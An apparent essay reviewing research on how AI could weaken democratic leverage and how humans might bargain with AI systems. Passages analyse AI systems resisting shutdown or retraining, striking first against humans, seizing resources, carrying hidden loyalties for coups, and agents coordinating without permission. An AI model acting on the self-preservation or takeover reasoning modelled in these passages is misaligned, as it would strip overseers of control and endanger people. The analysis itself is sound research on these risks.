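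Democracy has been common for about two hundred years, after about five thousand in which dictatorship was the norm. Garfinkel (2021) argues in *Is democracy a fad?* that trends as long as democracy's often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece largely died out after a few centuries, and European witch-hunting rose and fell within about two centuries. He estimated a roughly four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies. One reader objected that he had not counted the two-century trends that lasted, and that odds nearer to even would be safer until someone had. The objection seems fair, because we can't tell from a few examples how common reversals are.

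Garfinkel also gives a reason to expect this trend to reverse. Acemoglu and Robinson argued that industry made democracy less costly for the rich and made refusing it more dangerous. Garfinkel argues that full automation would undo both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would stop working, and machines could put down protests. Democracy would also threaten the rich more than it does now. Most people would live on welfare payments and a few on investments, so hardly anyone could claim to have earned a fortune by working, and voters would have more reason to demand heavy redistribution. That redistribution would also disrupt production less than breaking up a car factory does today. In Boix's terms, Garfinkel expects democracy to cost the rich more and repression to become easier.

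The public could lose influence well before machines can do all work. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a loop in which AI widens inequality, inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. In a later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), they identify elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent as the links, and warn that a shock such as mass displacement of workers could speed up the loop. In the commitment model, by contrast, greater inequality makes the poor more dangerous and harder to refuse. Both effects may be real, because inequality gives the poor more reason to revolt and the rich more money to stop them.

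Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of why elites extended the franchise to AI. Unrest in nineteenth-century Europe physically endangered the rich and stopped their factories. He argues that AI could reduce both dangers, because machines would do the work and surveillance would deter crowds. People absorbed in virtual worlds might not bother to protest. He thinks the result could be worse than feudalism. A feudal lord was good at fighting but couldn't grow his own food, so he protected peasants in return for their labour, whereas someone who owned enough capable robots wouldn't need other people. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, which is a weaker claim than Garfinkel's.

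The public could lose its leverage without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people influence governments and economies deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without noticing, because both need people's participation to run. A company or government that replaces people with AI gains an advantage over those that don't, so each has a reason to keep doing it even if all of them end up worse off. The ruling group could also lose control once officials rely on AI systems whose decisions they can't understand, which might leave the public with no group of people to bargain with.

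*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gave the problem its best-known name, by analogy with the resource curse. Rulers who get their revenue from oil can neglect their citizens, and states and companies that get theirs from AI could do the same, though Drago and Laine deny that this is inevitable. In an earlier essay, which he has since marked as out of date, Drago compared AI that can do most human work to coal or oil, because only very rich organisations could produce it and a few of them would control it. Coal fits this comparison poorly because Britain had more than a million coal miners around the time of the First World War, and they could bring the country to a halt by striking. Oil made rulers more independent because extracting it took so few people.

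Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar look at power within the ruling group in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Even a dictator now relies on officers and officials, and anyone plotting a coup needs accomplices. AI could remove that need in three ways. A leader could have an AI workforce loyal only to him. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people trust. A few people could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at cyberattacks, strategy or weapons design. The report names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, even in established democracies. Ministers and generals could therefore lose their leverage along with everyone else. For example, a defence minister's access to officers would matter little if machines did the fighting.

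*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments should pass it before they stop depending on workers, because afterwards they will have no incentive to. The paper supports this by stating that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly well but have little say in government. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, finds that current models differ widely on which jobs AI threatens. It also describes how AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital, which gives technology companies a stronger interest in influencing their regulators.

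### Work, force and revenue

Automating work, automating the security forces and replacing taxes on wages would weaken different kinds of leverage, and they need not happen together.

Automation lowers the cost of replacing workers. In the earlier example, the most a ruler would pay workers fell from 60 to 15 once a machine could do their job for 15. Carvalho explains why AI might make nearly everyone cheaper to replace. Earlier machines mostly took over physical tasks, and displaced workers moved to jobs that required more thought. If AI takes over the thinking too, workers may have no better jobs to move to. Wages could rise for a while first, because the tasks that machines can't yet do become more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages grow and then collapse before automation is complete. If they are right, we can learn little from good wages about how much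 leverage workers will have ten years later.

People could also become easier to replace without any improvement in AI. Carvalho's example is AlphaCode, a program that performed about as well as the median entrant in programming contests. Its successor beat 85 per cent of entrants in 2023. A student who reads about these results may decide not to learn to code. The next generation of programmers would then be less skilled, so the same program could replace more of them. This is conjecture, but people might give up some of their leverage because they expect to lose it.

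The leverage workers get from threatening to strike could pass to the companies that own the AI. Carvalho imagines these companies cutting off a country or firm that depends on their systems, which he compares to a national strike. A company could do this with a single decision, without having to persuade thousands of people to stop work as a union does.

Automating the army and police could weaken the threat of overthrow. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human security forces restrain a government in two ways. The government can't do too much harm to the population its soldiers and police come from, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. Suppose a ruler has ten units, and a revolt succeeds if at least five refuse to shoot. If each unit has an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, the revolt succeeds 62 per cent of the time. If the ruler replaces three units with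 machines that always obey, the chance falls to 23 per cent. If he replaces six, it falls to zero, even though the remaining four are each as likely to refuse as before. Real soldiers watch what other units do, so their choices aren't independent, but a ruler still doesn't have to automate the whole army to prevent refusals from bringing him down.

Robot soldiers would help a ruler only if they obeyed reliably, and hidden loyalties could prevent that. They also wouldn't stop a strike, so if people still ran the power stations, they could hurt the ruler by refusing to work, much as Iran's oil workers hurt the shah.

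The effect on revenue is harder to predict. Workers have received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and governments now rely heavily on taxing their citizens. If AI did most of the work, governments could tax the profits from AI instead, and would have less reason to care whether citizens were educated or productive. Evidence from oil-producing countries suggests that this kind of revenue can help a dictatorship last, but there is much less evidence that it would turn a democracy into one.

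AI income also differs from oil income in who holds it. Oil became most useful to rulers after they nationalised it, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. Carvalho expects that as taxes on wages fall and demand for welfare rises, governments will strike a deal with these companies, which will gain a say in how the money is spent. He also describes a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. The family used to pay tax when it sold cars and hired staff, but now it buys and sells almost nothing. In both cases the government still depends on other people's money, and those who can refuse to pay are now a small group of owners.

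### Why existing votes may not protect people

The commitment model of 2000 assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. Without that assumption, the vote binds rulers only as long as removing it would be worse for them than keeping it.

Suppose democracy costs an elite 20 a year in taxes, or 200 over the next ten years. Ending elections would cost it 150 in strikes, 50 in unpaid taxes and 150 in the risk that soldiers would side with the public. The total is 350, so the elite keeps elections. If automation cuts the damage from strikes to 15, the total falls to 215, which is still more than 200. Elections could continue unchanged until automated forces also cut the risk from soldiers to 15. The total would then be 80, and the elite would gain 120 by ending elections.

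This leaves out people's attachment to the constitution, which may be the strongest barrier to taking away the vote in an old democracy. Britain and the United States ended conscription without anyone losing the vote. But that removed only one source of the public's leverage, and a democracy that survived losing one might not survive losing more. The American South after 1890 shows that people can lose the vote when nobody enforces their right to it.

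Rulers might also keep elections but make them matter less. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens would still elect the politicians, who would decide less. The law might also become too complicated for most people to use against the government without an AI's help.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models another way votes could lose their influence. An elite needs a majority to pass the policy it prefers, but it can pay to change people's opinions, and the cost per person rises as it changes more minds. Suppose a policy is worth 10 to the elite, and shifting a share x of the public costs 1,000x². The elite will pay to shift up to 10 per cent of the public, enough to overturn an opposing majority of up to 60 per cent. If AI makes persuasion ten times cheaper,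 the elite will pay to shift up to 32 per cent, enough to overturn a majority of up to 82 per cent.

In Kunievsky's model, a single elite that isn't sure what it will want next tends to keep the public split nearly evenly, so that it can later change the result cheaply. Two rival elites that take turns in power may instead each build majorities that the other can't afford to undo. Kunievsky does not specify whether the elite means well, and assumes that money can buy opinions at a predictable price. Voters who distrust everything they read might be harder to persuade than this assumption implies.

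### The closing window

Whether people can secure a lasting share of power may depend on when they ask for it. In the earlier bargain, ten years are worth 100 each, and each side loses 100 in a revolt. The public has an even chance of winning this year, so revolting now is worth 400 to it. Suppose that by next year the rulers will have automated both work and the security forces, leaving the public no chance of winning from then on.

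As before, the rulers can credibly offer at most this year's 100, so the public does better by revolting. Only an arrangement that still binds the rulers after the public has lost its strength can prevent a revolt, so a law that the rulers can repeal next year isn't enough. Suppose a binding arrangement gave the public 100 this year and 34 in each of the next nine years. The public would get 406 in total and the rulers 594, compared with 400 each from a revolt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that agreements to share power after AI matches human abilities are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

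The result changes if the public's strength fades slowly. Suppose its chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year.

| Year | Chance of winning | What revolting now is worth | Smallest payment that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 400 | 95 |
| 2 | 45% | 305 | 85 |
| 3 | 40% | 220 | 75 |
| 4 | 35% | 145 | 65 |
| 5 | 30% | 80 | 55 |
| 6 | 25% | 25 | 25 |
| 7 to 10 | 20% or less | 0 | 0 |

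Each payment makes up for what the public loses by waiting another year. No payment is more than the 100 available, so the rulers can buy peace every time and never have to offer anything permanent. The public receives a total of 400, as much as it could have expected from revolting at the start. From the seventh year it receives nothing and can't do anything about it. In this example, a sudden loss of strength leads to either a revolt or a binding agreement, while a gradual loss lets the rulers take over peacefully.

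A public that doesn't see the change coming does even worse. It would accept 50 this year because it would expect to keep its even chance and receive similar payments later.

Forecasts of the pace of change vary enormously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI will likely bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while Garfinkel wrote about a decline of democracy over several centuries. Citizens of a democracy also have an easier option than revolt, which is to vote for a binding arrangement while they are still strong enough to enforce the result. Several of these writers have suggested what the arrangement might contain.

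### Open models, rivals and abundance

Ordinary people would have AI too. Developers publish some models for anyone to download and run, and these open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months. Carvalho thought the release of one open model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025 made it more likely that advanced AI would be cheap and widely available. That would make it harder for AI companies to threaten to cut anyone off. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that widely available AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could draft policy proposals and manage campaigns for grassroots groups. This would ease the collective action problem by reducing the time and money needed to organise.

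Carvalho replies that the most useful systems may still need huge amounts of computing power to run, that governments may restrict AI on security grounds, and that a few companies could dominate the products built on top of cheap models. A short lag also matters more when progress is fast. If technology advanced ten times faster, a six-month lead would put rulers ahead by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace.

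Open models also don't restore the public's ability to threaten to withhold its labor. An accountant who can download a program that does her job is no harder to replace, because her employer can download it too, which may make replacing her even cheaper.

Divisions among the powerful may also give the public less leverage than they once did. Competition among politicians helped many women, and perhaps some working men, to get the vote. But rivals look for allies who have something to offer. If machines can work and fight, the public may have only its votes to offer, and those are valuable only as long as the rivals intend to respect the count. Forethought worries that one leader with a loyal AI workforce could stop needing allies. Competition between countries may not help people much either. It once gave states a reason to educate workers and train soldiers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect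 it to push states towards automation instead.

Still, rival leaders might agree to hold elections to avoid fighting one another, as in the models of democracy without redistribution. Such elections need some balance of strength among the leaders, so the arrangement could fail if one became much stronger than the others.

If economic output grew a hundredfold, a ruling group could give everyone today's average income with 1 per cent of it. Even a ruler who cared very little about the public might pay that, and many rulers care more. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts, in which rulers leave everyone else to starve. Carvalho replies that people who live apart from the public and never need its help may lose their sympathy for it. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might compete with people for land and energy, making food and housing expensive even if entertainment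 cost almost nothing.

Even a generous government would be transferring income rather than control. Growth makes income easier to give away, but giving up control is as great a loss to a ruler as before. A citizen whose whole income comes from the government also has to worry about losing it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such redistribution would give the state economic leverage over its people, whereas taxation had given people leverage over the state.

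Many democracies did not arise from threats, and very few of Treisman's cases fitted the commitment theory. If rulers rarely shared power to prevent a revolution, the loss of the public's ability to start one might do less damage than these writers expect. This evidence should at least lower our confidence in forecasts based on the theory, and Garfinkel himself warns against relying heavily on any single explanation of democracy.

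But protest preceded most of those cases too, and many of the rulers' mistakes brought them down only because other people could take advantage of them. When Pinochet lost his referendum in 1988, he reportedly asked the other commanders for emergency powers, and they refused. A dictator whose forces obeyed only him could have made the same mistake and stayed in office.

### Are people still needed?

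All these forecasts assume that AI will replace most workers, and so far it hasn't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study of American jobs, found that overall employment was still growing. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Census surveys that year found that only a minority of American firms used AI.

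AI has often made people who use it at work more productive. Carvalho cites evidence from customer support, medical diagnosis and software development. An employer has less reason to replace workers whom AI makes more useful, though it may also need fewer of them.

Some firms have already cut jobs and cited AI as the reason. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) begins with Jack Dorsey's company Block, which announced a cut from 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. The article nevertheless argues that automation could benefit workers, provided it vastly outperforms them, because of its effect on prices and on the tasks that remain bottlenecks.

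An invented example shows how that could happen. A repair needs a diagnosis and an hour of manual work, and customers will pay 100 for both. A human expert charges 60 for the diagnosis, which leaves 40 for the repairer. If a machine can make the diagnosis for 55, the expert loses the job and the repairer can earn at most 45. If the machine does it for 1, the repairer could earn up to 99. The repairer's leverage grows as machines get better at everything except the manual work. But the gain lasts only until a robot can do that work too, and before then displaced experts may learn to do repairs and bid down what repairers can charge.

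Workers also have to act together to use whatever leverage they keep. The New Republic argues that industrial workers had time to form unions, while AI eliminates jobs before the people in them see themselves as a group. Its main example is tech workers, who had little tradition of organising. This is a serious concern because Dahlum and colleagues found that democracy was more likely to follow campaigns led by industrial workers, who shared factories and unions.

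A government may still need some people long after it can do without most of them. Carvalho notes that one Taiwanese company makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and that one Dutch company makes the machines that print them. The engineers who keep such plants running could do enormous damage by walking out. They might demand votes for everyone, but they could also settle for very high pay. Ten thousand engineers are much cheaper to buy off than ten million workers, so most people could lose their leverage while AI still depended on human labour.

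## Bargains between humans and AI systems

Humans might have to bargain with AI systems if the systems pursued goals of their own and were hard to switch off. Humans would start out as the ruling group because they own the machines and write the laws.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that humans should give capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. The aim is to protect people, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve anything. It concerns systems that have goals humans don't share, can anticipate what humans will do, and have roughly human abilities, with a wide margin either way. Humans can switch off a much weaker system and could do little about a much stronger one, so, like Paine's dictators, they have reason to share power only with challengers of middling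 strength.

### Why each side would strike first

Under current law an AI system is its owner's property. If a company's system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the law allows this. The old system can't achieve its own goals after a shutdown, so it has reason to resist. If it does, the government will side with the company, using the police and perhaps the army. The company gets the benefit of the replacement but bears only part of the danger, which everyone shares.

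In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and an AI system each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The payoff numbers in the model are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

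Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against a peaceful opponent an attack brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against a hostile one it brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma depends on a surprise attack being worth more than peace. If such an attack brought only 2,500, peace would last as long as each side expected the other to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible and say they chose the hardest case.

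A promise not to delete the system might stop it from rebelling, but threatening to punish it doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. In one version of the game, which includes penalties for mistreating AI systems, an exploited system gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500, which is 1,500 less than they would get by breaking the promise, so the system has reason to doubt that they will keep it. The arrangement is also fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the system the 1,000 it needs and still have the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

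### What contracts would change

A contract not to attack would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Courts can enforce small contracts, though. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, while an attack would bring 5,000. But an attack ends all trade, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than an attack would have brought.

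The system's leverage would be the threat to withhold future vaccines from humans who broke these contracts. That meets part of the test Meng and colleagues set for shared power, because breaking a contract would harm the ruling group, even though the system has no vote.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. That isn't quite right, because the trades must also be frequent or large enough. If both sides value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, endless trade is worth ten times one year's earnings. At 100 trades a year that comes to 3,000, which is less than an attack is worth, however long the trade lasts. Matching the attack would take at least 167 trades a year. A busy AI economy might easily manage that, but if there were only a few contracts a year, each would have to be worth much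 more to keep the peace.

Past gains from trade don't deter an attack, because the attacker can keep them. If one side expects trade to end, it gains by attacking first, which gives the other side reason to attack even sooner. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation needs a game with no fixed last round. Humans therefore have to stay useful to AI systems for cooperation to last.

People might still have useful work to offer AI systems that did every job better than they could. In the article's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. The accountant has what economists call a comparative advantage. A system that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines and save its chips for more valuable work. People don't need chips to live, but they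 do need energy, so a system that was short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But all of this trade was between people, and the gap in ability between people and advanced AI systems might be much larger than the gaps among people.

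War also remains possible with contracts, since a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Each side needs some assurance that the other intends to trade. A law granting the rights could provide that assurance, much as, in Weingast's account, a constitution helps citizens know what to expect of one another.

### Growing strength and doubtful promises

An AI system with its own money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that a stronger system will still keep the peace if it expects to gain more from trade than from an attack, because an attack could fail and would destroy things it wants.

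This reply works less well when strength shifts quickly. Powell found that it can be worth fighting to prevent a concession that suddenly makes one side much stronger. Humans might therefore attack an AI system because it was trading so successfully. The article's proposal partly allows for this by denying AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private, and by letting the law withdraw the other rights from systems that increase their ability to harm people. But humans would still have to notice the build-up while they were strong enough to stop it.

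*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers a similar objection to its proposal for AI-run companies, or "A-corps". The objection is that a system might behave well until it had the resources to turn on people, and that an A-corp would help it get them. The paper argues that without an A-corp such a system would gather resources less visibly, that the law could confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that A-corps doing well from trade would want to stop rogue systems. These answers are reasonable as long as the courts are stronger than the A-corps.

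AI systems may also not have the goals the game assumes. A system that cares only about finishing its current task has no stake in future trades, and one that wants humans out of the way can't get that by trading with them. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player and argue that copies with identical goals might act as one. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had coordinated without permission, but this doesn't show that they shared any aim beyond their immediate task. If AI systems have different goals, a contract with one gives the others no reason to remain peaceful.

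Humans don't act as a single party either. A parliament that grants AI systems contract rights can later repeal them. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would keep these rights in place because trade makes both sides richer. Trade would make both sides richer than war would, but the owner of an obedient system already gets everything it earns. Granting the system rights would cost the owner money, while everyone would share the gain in safety.

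A country can break bargains that benefit it if the people who break them profit. The article's footnotes give the example of Portugal's Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because they couldn't recover debts from people in the Inquisition's prisons. Portugal lost trade, but the Inquisition kept the money and used it to find more victims, and the king could do little to stop it.

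Foreign companies are a more hopeful example. They can't vote, but Salib and Goldstein point out that few governments tax them so heavily that their property and contract rights become worthless, since that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. However, an AI system running on its owner's computers may not be able to take its business elsewhere, as a foreign company can.

Because legal change is slow, Salib and Goldstein want to start it before the danger arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends early work on institutions for the rights of digital beings. But ruling groups have little selfish reason to concede anything to challengers who can't yet threaten them. By the time AI systems were strong enough to threaten humans, they might be gaining strength too fast for a deal.

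### When the strong can simply take

If AI systems became much stronger than humans, gains from trade would not by themselves protect people. Suppose a strong group would gain 5 from a single deal with a weak one. If it seized the weak group's resources instead, it would gain 20 and lose 10 in the process, leaving it with 10, which is more than the deal offers. Comparative advantage explains why trade can be better than no dealings at all, but it doesn't show that trade is better than theft. European settlers in North America bought furs from native peoples and still took their land.

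Trade is worth more to the strong group when it can be repeated. If trade brings the strong group 5 a year, and it values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, trade is worth 50 in total, so it does better to trade than to seize. If machines then take over most of the weak group's work and trade brings in only 0.5 a year, the total falls to 5, and the strong group again does better to seize.

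Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what might restrain an AI system that cares nothing for human welfare and is too strong for any government to punish. One possibility is competition. If several equally strong systems controlled different areas, people could move away from the systems that took the most, so each would have reason to take less.

A single system with no rivals might still prefer a regular tax to taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to go on producing. In Thompson's model the system taxes when

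δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose a powerful AI system can either take everything from humans, which gets it 20 in the first year and 2 in each later year, or collect a tax of 8 every year. It will choose the tax as long as it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. Thompson expects such a system to be patient, since software with backups has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have suggested building AI systems that care only about the short term, so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful system with no interest in the future would take everything at once.

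But patience restrains the system only if production falls after it takes everything, so people are protected here by the difficulty of replacing them. If robots could keep the mines running, so that s was 10 instead of 2, δ would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible for a system that prefers income now to income later.

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI system gets only one chance to take from people. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, so the system has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson adapts this strategy from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The strategy could protect goods that people haven't made yet, but not land, mines or power stations.

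People could avoid the worst outcome and still not be free. Thompson notes that his reasoning also applies to slavery, in which a patient owner would feed and educate people if that made them produce more. He also suggests that an AI system might accept limits, such as a fixed tax rate, to encourage people to produce. Similarly, the ruler in Myerson's model accepts a parliament because he needs its members' work.

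### Ants and the ability to talk

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) responds to the common argument that advanced AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace thinks we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't explain a deal to them. Ants could clean places we can't reach or stay out of our kitchens, and we could give them food in return. She broadly rejects the explanation that the strong have no need to trade with the weak because they can take what they want. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so the comparison gives little reason to expect AI systems to refuse to trade.

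Grace makes a good point that people don't trade with ants largely because they can't talk to them, but being able to talk doesn't make theft less attractive. Hume imagined creatures that were rational but powerless. People could presumably have talked to them, yet he still thought they could own nothing that people wanted. The Athenians and the Melians spoke the same language and negotiated, and Athens conquered Melos anyway.

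Critics also argue that an AI system strong enough to take control could eventually build something that did people's work better, since human bodies are the best tool for very few purposes. Defenders of trade answer that AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, among other things, and that nobody has properly explained how they would end that dependence. Attacking now would therefore probably be self-defeating. But a patient system that expected to need people for only another ten years could trade peacefully until then, and people would find it hard to tell it from one that meant to go on trading.

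## Proposals for keeping power shared

In the closing-window example, a sudden loss of the public's strength could end peacefully only if some arrangement still bound the rulers afterwards. People have proposed taxes and shares set up in advance, AI delegates for voters, outside checks on AI companies, and AI systems that refuse to help with coups. Someone would have to enforce any of these later, when the public may be able to do little about a breach.

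### Machines that refuse

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help anyone, including the companies' own executives, seize power illegally. It also recommends checking the systems for hidden loyalties.

Anthropic published a rule of this kind in the constitution for its AI model Claude, released in January 2026. The company notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure of power, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution absolutely forbids helping in the most extreme cases. In other cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, openly, and subject to courts and a free press.

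Refusals like these would raise the chance that resistance succeeds. In the earlier example, a ruler was safe once he had replaced six of his ten units with machines that always obeyed, but he would be in danger again if the machines might refuse.

Anthropic has good reason to ask about legitimacy as well as legality. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws on its own. The vote reached the two-thirds majority the constitution required, after the police had arrested many Communist members or driven them into hiding. A machine that checked only whether the vote was legal might have gone along with it. But a machine that judges legitimacy for itself could wrongly refuse to defend an elected government in a confusing emergency. Human soldiers can make that mistake too, though they are less likely to all make it at the same time.

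The bigger weakness is that Anthropic controls the training. Under its constitution, Claude should not resist when the company corrects, retrains or shuts it down. If thieves stole the model, Claude should stop helping them but not fight back. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify an AI system's values, and a system that could resist correction would be dangerous if its values were bad. The precaution is sensible, but it would let plotters inside a company train the refusals away, whereas a general cannot quickly change what his soldiers will refuse to do. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has trained others for specialised uses.

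A government that dislikes one company's limits can look for another supplier, so a model's refusal achieves little if an equally capable model will obey. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day, though it said the agreement included similar limits.

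### Several suppliers

Rival suppliers could also make refusals harder to get around. Suppose all ten of the ruler's units are now machines, and each company's model has a 90 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order. Copies of the same model all decide the same way, and the order fails if five units refuse.

| Who supplies the ten units | Chance that the order fails | Chance if plotters control one supplier |
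|---|---|---|
| One company | 90% | 0% |
| Three companies, with 4, 3 and 3 units | 97% | 81% |
| Five companies, with 2 units each | 99% | 95% |

The table holds only if the models decide independently. They may not if the companies train them on similar data or take instructions from the same government. Using more suppliers helps protect against a coup, but it also gives spies more places from which to steal the strongest models.

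Forethought recommends sharing access to the most capable AI among several independent institutions, which would have a similar effect. Legislatures and courts would have to enforce this, perhaps with help from companies that would lose business if one rival took over. Forethought thinks even powerful leaders have reason to agree to safeguards now, because none of them knows who would win a struggle for control, which would be a real-life version of Rawls's veil of ignorance. They would have this reason only until one of them became confident of winning.

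### Taxes and shares set up in advance

*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. If the rate is 10 per cent, a company that charges $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. Each country would tax the tokens its own residents use, so countries with no AI companies would get revenue too. The cloud companies that run the models would check how many tokens an AI company had sold. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. *Position* acknowledges that only these inspections would work today.

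A token tax would do little to make workers harder to replace. In the earlier example, a machine did a worker's job for 15. A 10 per cent tax would raise that to 16.50, and it would take a 300 per cent tax to raise it to the 60 that the worker was worth. *Position* would also exempt AI that businesses sell to other businesses, to avoid discouraging investment, so a firm that replaced its accountants with a program would probably pay no tax on it.

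A government that no longer needed its citizens would still want the revenue, so it would have reason to keep collecting the tax. But it would have less reason to spend it on them, even if the tax had been passed early.

Critics say that such a tax would slow innovation and drive AI companies abroad. *Position* replies that governments could spare small firms and phase the tax in only once AI profits become transformative. This delay is hard to reconcile with its argument for acting early. Parliament could pass a law now that takes effect later, but the companies would have years to lobby for its repeal while the public grew weaker. The United States could also punish countries that taxed its companies, as it threatened to do over taxes on digital services. *Position* suggests that a group of countries such as the European Union would be harder to pressure. Companies that run open models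 on their own computers would escape the cloud companies' checks, so governments might need an international register of advanced chips.

If citizens owned part of the AI companies, that might last longer than a promise to pay them. South Korea and Taiwan gave farmers land, which was harder to take back than money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but the state constitution protects only the fund's capital. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. Shares that people own individually would be safer from that kind of cut.

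Suppose the shares pay citizens 20 a year, or 200 over ten years, and automation has reduced the harm citizens can do to the elite to 80. The elite would gain 120 by cancelling the shares. But big investors hold their wealth under the same company law. If the cancellation frightened them into withdrawing money, and this cost the elite another 130, the elite would lose 10 overall. Everyone would also lose the same thing on the same day, which in Weingast's account makes it easier for people to resist together.

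The proposal makes a promise more believable by relying on courts and rich shareholders to enforce it. But those shareholders might not object if the government cancelled only the shares it had given away. People may also lose their shares by selling them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply to managers and financiers. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people who urgently needed money couldn't then raise it by selling their shares.

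### An AI delegate for every citizen

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that learns their political views and votes for them on every bill. Citizens could overrule their agents at any time. The agents would have time to read legislation, which ordinary people don't, so a country could in principle do without elected representatives.

This would make formal power easier to use. It would not improve the public's chances in a revolt or make anyone harder to replace, so the rulers would still have to choose to respect the results. Lavi calls this the most pressing worry about the idea. Powerful people would have to set up the system and then step aside, and people who seek power rarely want to give it up. She replies with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the system has at least a small chance of being used if somebody develops it and none if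 nobody does.

The wager leaves out what a government could do with a half-built system. An agent that can vote on someone's behalf has to know that person's politics in detail, so a ruler who could read the agents would know exactly who opposed him. British tenants mostly voted with their landlords until the secret ballot was introduced. Lavi answers that armies and banks manage to protect their secrets, and that people need political privacy less when power is widely distributed. But they need that privacy most if the attempt to distribute power fails. Whoever trained the agents could also shift millions of votes slightly without anyone noticing.

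Open models would give people AI that no government or company could cut off, but criminals would get it too. In July 2026 Anthropic declined to sign a public letter supporting such models. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but added that the company had never called for a ban. One compromise would give courts, legislatures and the press secure access to the strongest models, and everyone else access to weaker ones. This would help them keep up with a president or a company, but citizens would have to trust those institutions.

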